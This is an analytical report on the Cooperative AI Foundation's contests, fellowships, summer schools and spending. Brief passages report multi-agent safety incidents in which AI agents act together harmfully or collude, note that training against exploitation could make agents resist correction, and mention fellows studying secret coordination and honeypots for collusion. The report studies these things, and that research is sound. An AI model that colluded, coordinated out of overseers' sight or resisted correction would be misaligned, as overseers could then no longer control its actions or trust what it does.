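| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| New scenarios in the final evaluation | 51 | 14 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 15 |

The success rate makes the agents look better than they were. After accounting for chance and differences between scenarios, Smith and colleagues found that only five agents clearly outperformed a baseline they call the rational agent. The average score was 0.426. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

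The best agents differed from the rational-agent baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This result is awkward for a funder that wants differential progress, because persuasion is also useful for manipulation.

These scores are now dated. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Some agents may therefore have failed because the model was weak in general rather than because they were bad at cooperating, and a contest with only one model cannot separate the two explanations. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final test, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios.

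Both contests led to published research, as CAIF had planned. The Melting Pot analysis appeared at NeurIPS 2024, and Smith and colleagues published their analysis of the other contest at NeurIPS 2025.

### When ranking rewards harm

Concordia's software was still changing during the contest, which made the contest harder to run. The contest used version 1.8.9, and in August 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced Google DeepMind's release of version 2.0. Anyone comparing new agents with those from 2024 may have to run the old ones again.

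Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University raised a more basic problem in July 2026, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Most contests reward a high rank, and a contestant can improve its rank by harming a rival. Suppose an agent has 100 points, its closest rival has 105, and the agent can give up 1 point to destroy 10 of the rival's. It should refuse if only points matter, but if only rank matters it should accept, because it then wins by 99 to 95, even though the two have lost 11 points in total. A contest meant to find cooperative agents would then reward them for harming rivals.

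Oesterheld's solution is to divide the contestants into two groups. Each agent plays only against members of the other group and is ranked only within its own, so harming an opponent no longer improves its rank. But each agent also meets fewer opponents, which makes the scores less reliable. With 40 contestants, each would face 20 others instead of 39. (Oesterheld writes 19 instead of 20, apparently by mistake.) Outsiders could also combine the two rankings, which would restore the incentive to harm opponents.

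He thinks the problem is small in simple games, where agents have few ways to hurt each other without losing much themselves. It is greatest when there are few contestants, because each opponent is then more likely to be a close rival.

Melting Pot had a different problem. Entries played with the organisers' bots rather than each other, so harming a partner could not hurt a rival team. They presumably attacked the bots because it increased their own earnings. Using two groups would not have prevented this, but a score that included the bots' earnings might have. Concordia's final round did create an incentive for spite, because a few finalists played each other for rank. Oesterheld's solution would have been impractical there, since it would have left each finalist with only two or three opponents.

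CAIF's blog lists no third contest up to September 2026. If CAIF runs another, it will need to fix both problems.

### From single agents to groups

In their report for 2023, the trustees planned to take a leading role in testing language models for cooperative abilities and "dispositions". Marta Bieńkiewicz, who managed the foundation's policy work, presented Concordia in its *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) as one of the first steps towards standards for such tests. She argued that regulators and developers should test interacting agents together, and that AI agents may need IDs that let people trace the agents' actions. For 2025, the trustees planned further work on multi-agent tests.

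CAIF also became more interested in AI that helps people cooperate. Bieńkiewicz gave the example of a negotiation in which neither side can risk being seen offering a compromise. Each could tell an AI mediator in confidence what it would accept. If the two positions overlapped, the mediator could help them reach a deal, and if not, it would erase the information.

The Cooperative AI Foundation returned to the subject in October 2025 with a post on what success in this area would look like. In 2026 it published posts on AI for democracy and on AI representatives that deliberate for people, although that year's joint funding call excludes such tools.

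In November 2025 CAIF published a post on the properties that agents need to interact safely. By the following summer, CAIF could draw on real incidents as well as experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, CAIF's research strategist Anderson (2026) discussed several cases in which groups of AI agents had acted together in harmful ways. Anderson argued that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, since each agent can do a task that looks harmless while the group does something dangerous. Agents based on the same model may also start to misbehave at the same time and for the same reason.

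He pointed out that Hammond and colleagues had warned of groups with dangerous abilities that no member has alone. That supports their classification, although its ten categories are broad enough to fit many possible incidents. Anderson also expects groups that go wrong to have more ambitious goals than their members, but concedes that the evidence is mixed.

The three kinds of failure also make it hard to decide how to train agents. Anderson argues that training them to work well together could make them too willing to follow a group, which encourages collusion. Training them to compete could lead to conflict, and training them to resist exploitation could make it harder for people to correct them. CAIF's stated aim of learning to control cooperation rather than simply encourage it therefore looks well chosen, but nobody yet knows how to balance these effects.

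Nearly two years after Bieńkiewicz called for tests of interacting agents, Anderson found almost none in the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. CAIF therefore seems to have had little influence on this part of the companies' practice so far.

CAIF has continued its policy work. In September, its *New Memo* (2026) announced proposals for governing systems with many agents, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), CAIF's page for a follow-up seminar on how governments, companies, civil society and researchers could coordinate their responsibilities.

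## The summer school, fellowships and retreats

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) needs far more people for its research agenda than its own small staff. It therefore offers an online course for newcomers, a summer school, places on other organisations' research programmes, a fellowship for doctoral students and a retreat for senior researchers. *Summer School 2026*, CAIF's call for the most recent school, describes the event as part of a "longer journey" that often begins with the online course.

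### The online course

CAIF put an introductory curriculum online in 2024. Students used parts of it to prepare for that year's summer school, and Impact Academy India taught a shorter version in its course on careers in AI safety. CAIF now runs an eight-week course based on the curriculum, with a weekly 90-minute discussion group. The course takes about five hours a week, or 36 to 44 hours in all.

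The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists eight topics for its course *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. The early ones include game theory and mixed-motive settings, and the last two are how the research could backfire and how to choose what to work on. CAIF expects little prior knowledge, and past participants include a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a lecturer in computer science. CAIF doesn't report how many people finish the course or go on to another of its programmes, although both would be easy to count.

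### The summer school

CAIF has run a summer school every year since 2023. CAIF's *Summer School 2024* offered "a firm grounding" in the field, and most attendees had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon. *Summer School 2025* kept this aim but also invited people from disciplines such as sociology and economics. In 2026 CAIF made the school an advanced programme for people already in the field.

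| Year | Attendees | Intended for | Main activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 50 | Early-career researchers interested in the field | Lectures on the fundamentals |
| 2024 | 46 | Students and early-career professionals | Lectures, from the basics to current research |
| 2025 | More than 65 | The same, including social scientists | Talks, posters and a team project |
| 2026 | 45 | People already working in or studying cooperative AI | Talks and posters, then a longer team project |

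In 2024 and 2025, CAIF judged applications on five criteria, including motivation, career stage and what the person would add to the group. In 2026, applicants first had to send a piece of their own writing from the previous two years, and CAIF invited only some of them to complete a full application. A blog post or research proposal was as acceptable as a published paper. CAIF advised people who had written nothing on the subject to start with the online course.

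Some attendees were already well into their research. In *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, Chacon-Chamorro (2025) describes presenting her doctoral work on how groups of AI agents cope with disruption, part of which she had already written up in a paper. In the final session, her team proposed measuring an agent's truthfulness by looking at the relevant information it leaves out. She notes that an agent may leave something out for strategic reasons, for safety or by accident, so a good test would also have to identify the reason.

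Teams spent the second half of the 2026 school, in Toronto, on projects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), they wrote a research proposal and then looked for weaknesses in it (red-teaming). The winning team asked whether changing what two bargaining agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, a change that makes neither side worse off.

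CAIF named eight people who won prizes or honourable mentions for projects and posters. Six of them had already held one of its PhD fellowships or a place on the Cape Town fellowship that it helps fund. People are moving between CAIF's programmes, but the summer school had at least twenty fewer places than in 2025, and giving places to existing fellows leaves fewer for newcomers.

### What the 74 per cent means

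CAIF reported that 74 per cent of attendees at its 2024 summer school said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI, the most precise result it has published about its training. Neither the trustees' report nor Tilli's summary of the impact report gives the response rate. If all 46 attendees answered, 34 reported more motivation. If only 23 answered, 17 did, which is 37 per cent of attendees. People who enjoyed the summer school may also have been more willing to fill in the survey.

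The figure could also understate the school's effect. CAIF selected partly for motivation, so some of the other 26 per cent may have been so committed when they arrived that they could hardly become more so.

CAIF's posts on the 2025 and 2026 summer schools give no survey results. If CAIF asked the same survey question every year, it could compare the introductory schools with the advanced one.

Without a follow-up or a comparison group, the survey can't show whether the enthusiasm lasted or whether the school caused it. CAIF has many more applicants than places, so it could choose by lottery among those near the cut-off and follow the careers of those admitted and those turned away. With so few places a year, it would need several years of data to detect an effect unless the effect were large.

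### Places on other programmes

CAIF also pays for early-career researchers to join programmes that other organisations run. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) covers two of these programmes. One is the fellowship run by Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which studies parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Aron Vallinder used the fellowship to study when stable norms of cooperation evolve among language-model agents that play public-goods games and other economic games. His mentor was Edward Hughes, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that led to CAIF's creation.

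The other is MATS, which pairs scholars with mentors in AI safety. CAIF sponsored two scholars. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has, and Zora Che studied how well language models can judge the reliability of their own knowledge and predict what others know. Both continued into the programme's extension phase and aimed to publish papers. CAIF lists the grant as $34,147, but its accounts record £54,544 for MATS in 2024. At the year-end exchange rate, that is almost exactly twice as much, so the smaller figure is probably the cost of one scholar.

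The Cape Town fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026, was larger. AI Safety South Africa ran it with partners, and CAIF provided money and research oversight. According to CAIF's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026), the organisers accepted about one in 100 applicants. The ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and their mentors included Conitzer and researchers from Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

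Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool to explore whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with each other.

The acceptance rate reflects high demand more than high standards. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (September 2025) offered flights from anywhere in the world, accommodation and $3,000 a month to people at any career stage. An offer like that will attract many people who aren't suited to the work.

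Money seems to have been scarcer than good candidates. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows, but in autumn 2025 they had funding for only six, which they thought too few for fellows to benefit much from each other. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend that made up 46 per cent. CAIF pledged $100,000, enough for nearly five fellows, on condition that the organisers raised another $35,000, though they expected CAIF to waive that condition.

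The Cape Town budget was about 40 per cent lower per person than the MATS grant, if $34,147 is the cost of supporting one MATS scholar. The two sums may not cover the same things, but the difference supports the organisers' claim that Cape Town can be a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States.

The fellowship has its own impact report, which was available by early June 2026. It could cover the fellows' research and presentations, but it came too early to show whether they would stay in the field.

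### The PhD fellowship

In 2023 CAIF put its plans for a fellowship on hold to concentrate on research grants. It launched a fellowship for current and future doctoral students in autumn 2024. It judged 30 per cent of the applications relevant and of high quality, and offered places to 16 people. Eight, called scholars, received full funding, and the other eight, called affiliates, received only the fellowship's other benefits.

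The trustees report 150 applications, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177. CAIF hasn't explained the difference. On the trustees' figures, about 45 applications passed the first assessment, and those applicants had roughly a one-in-three chance of a place. That rate is more informative than the overall acceptance rate, and CAIF has published nothing similar for its research grants.

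CAIF chose 14 fellows from 240 applications for the second cohort, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). It described this as a 35 per cent increase in applications, which fits the higher count for the first year. The increase would be 60 per cent from the lower count of 150. Using the higher count, the acceptance rate fell from 9 per cent to just under 6 per cent.

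CAIF selects fellows for the likely impact of their research, their academic record and their commitment to multi-agent problems. One 2026 fellow plans to study the internal circuits that allow AI agents to coordinate in secret. Another will build a test environment with "honeypot" agents, which act as bait to reveal whether other agents will collude.

All fellows receive budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, and invitations to CAIF's events. Scholars can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. CAIF wrote that the 2026 scholars ranked among the top 1 per cent of applicants. Taken literally, that means at most two people, compared with eight in the first cohort, though CAIF may have used the phrase loosely. The short description of the next round in CAIF's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* mentions the budgets but no living stipend, so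 CAIF may stop paying living costs.

Many of the fellows were already doing well without CAIF. Annie Ulichney, a 2026 fellow, had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Others worked with researchers whom CAIF already funds. Two of the first fellows belonged to Conitzer's lab, one was a student of Vinitsky, and Doshi-Velez co-supervises one of the second cohort. CAIF judges its support by whether it makes a difference, which here would mean changing what students work on or enabling them to do a PhD at all. It hasn't reported how often either has happened.

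One of the first fellows, Chandler Smith, was also a research engineer at CAIF. CAIF staff and outside experts assessed applications, but CAIF did not explain in its announcement how it had handled Smith's.

### Retreats and workshops

CAIF invites established researchers to its retreats, based on aims that change from year to year. About 30 people attended in July 2023. In June 2024, 38 people attended a retreat of about three days in Santa Cruz, California, where CAIF also held its summer school that month. The 2024 retreat participants came from universities, companies and nonprofits, where they worked on technical research, ethics and governance.

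In the review section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 report, the trustees wrote that a majority of survey respondents thought the retreat had led to new projects or collaborations. In their list of achievements on the next page, they changed this to a majority of participants, and Tilli used the same wording. A majority of the 38 participants would be at least 20 people, but if only 15 had answered the survey, eight would have been a majority of respondents.

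CAIF could check this claim more easily than the one about motivation, because a real collaboration usually produces a paper, a grant application or at least a draft. Neither the trustees nor Tilli gives an example.

CAIF also runs workshops on narrower subjects. In April 2023, CAIF and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, brought together about 25 people to discuss AI for institutions. According to CAIF's report for 2023, the workshop led to a website with short proposals for further work.

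At a 2026 workshop on AI for democracy, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), they agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. CAIF deserves credit for publishing an unflattering view of work it wants to encourage.

### What the events cost

CAIF spent £249,931 on events in 2024, or just under £3,000 for each of the 84 people at the summer school and the retreat. In 2023 it spent £148,313, or about £1,400 for each of the roughly 105 people at the school, the retreat and the institutions workshop.

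These estimates are rough because CAIF doesn't break down the totals, which exclude staff pay but may also include contest prizes, conference workshops and speakers' travel. Holding both main events in California may explain some of the increase. The Collective Intelligence Project may have paid for part of the 2023 workshop.

Attendees pay very little of the cost. The 2024 summer school charged students $350 and working professionals $700, including a hotel room and most meals, and CAIF offered to waive the fee for people with no employer or institution to pay it. CAIF's income from events that year was £7,038, equal to about 25 student fees.

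For the same money, CAIF could have paid for about 15 places on the Cape Town fellowship. Three months of supervised research probably does more for a career than four days of lectures, but the fellowship reaches far fewer people. CAIF can't judge which is the better use of its money without knowing what the people in each group did afterwards.

### What alumni did next

There is very little evidence on what attendees did afterwards, and the public evidence is mainly individual cases. The four summer schools had around 200 places in total, but CAIF's posts about them don't include the number of attendees who still work on cooperation.

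Claude Formanek, one of the first PhD fellows, became a research manager for the Cape Town fellowship and won the best poster prize at the 2026 summer school. Ratip Emin Berker, from the same cohort, was an assistant mentor in Cape Town. A former Cape Town fellow sought money through Manifund's *Beyond Single Agent Safety* to train language-model agents to cooperate, and planned to submit a paper to a major AI conference in September 2026.

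These cases show that some people stay in the field, but they are the easiest to find because people who leave don't appear in CAIF's posts. Also, Formanek and Berker were already doing doctoral research on cooperation when CAIF chose them.

PIBBSS advertises that its past fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and elsewhere. It doesn't give numbers, and the claim covers the whole fellowship, in which CAIF funds only some of the places.
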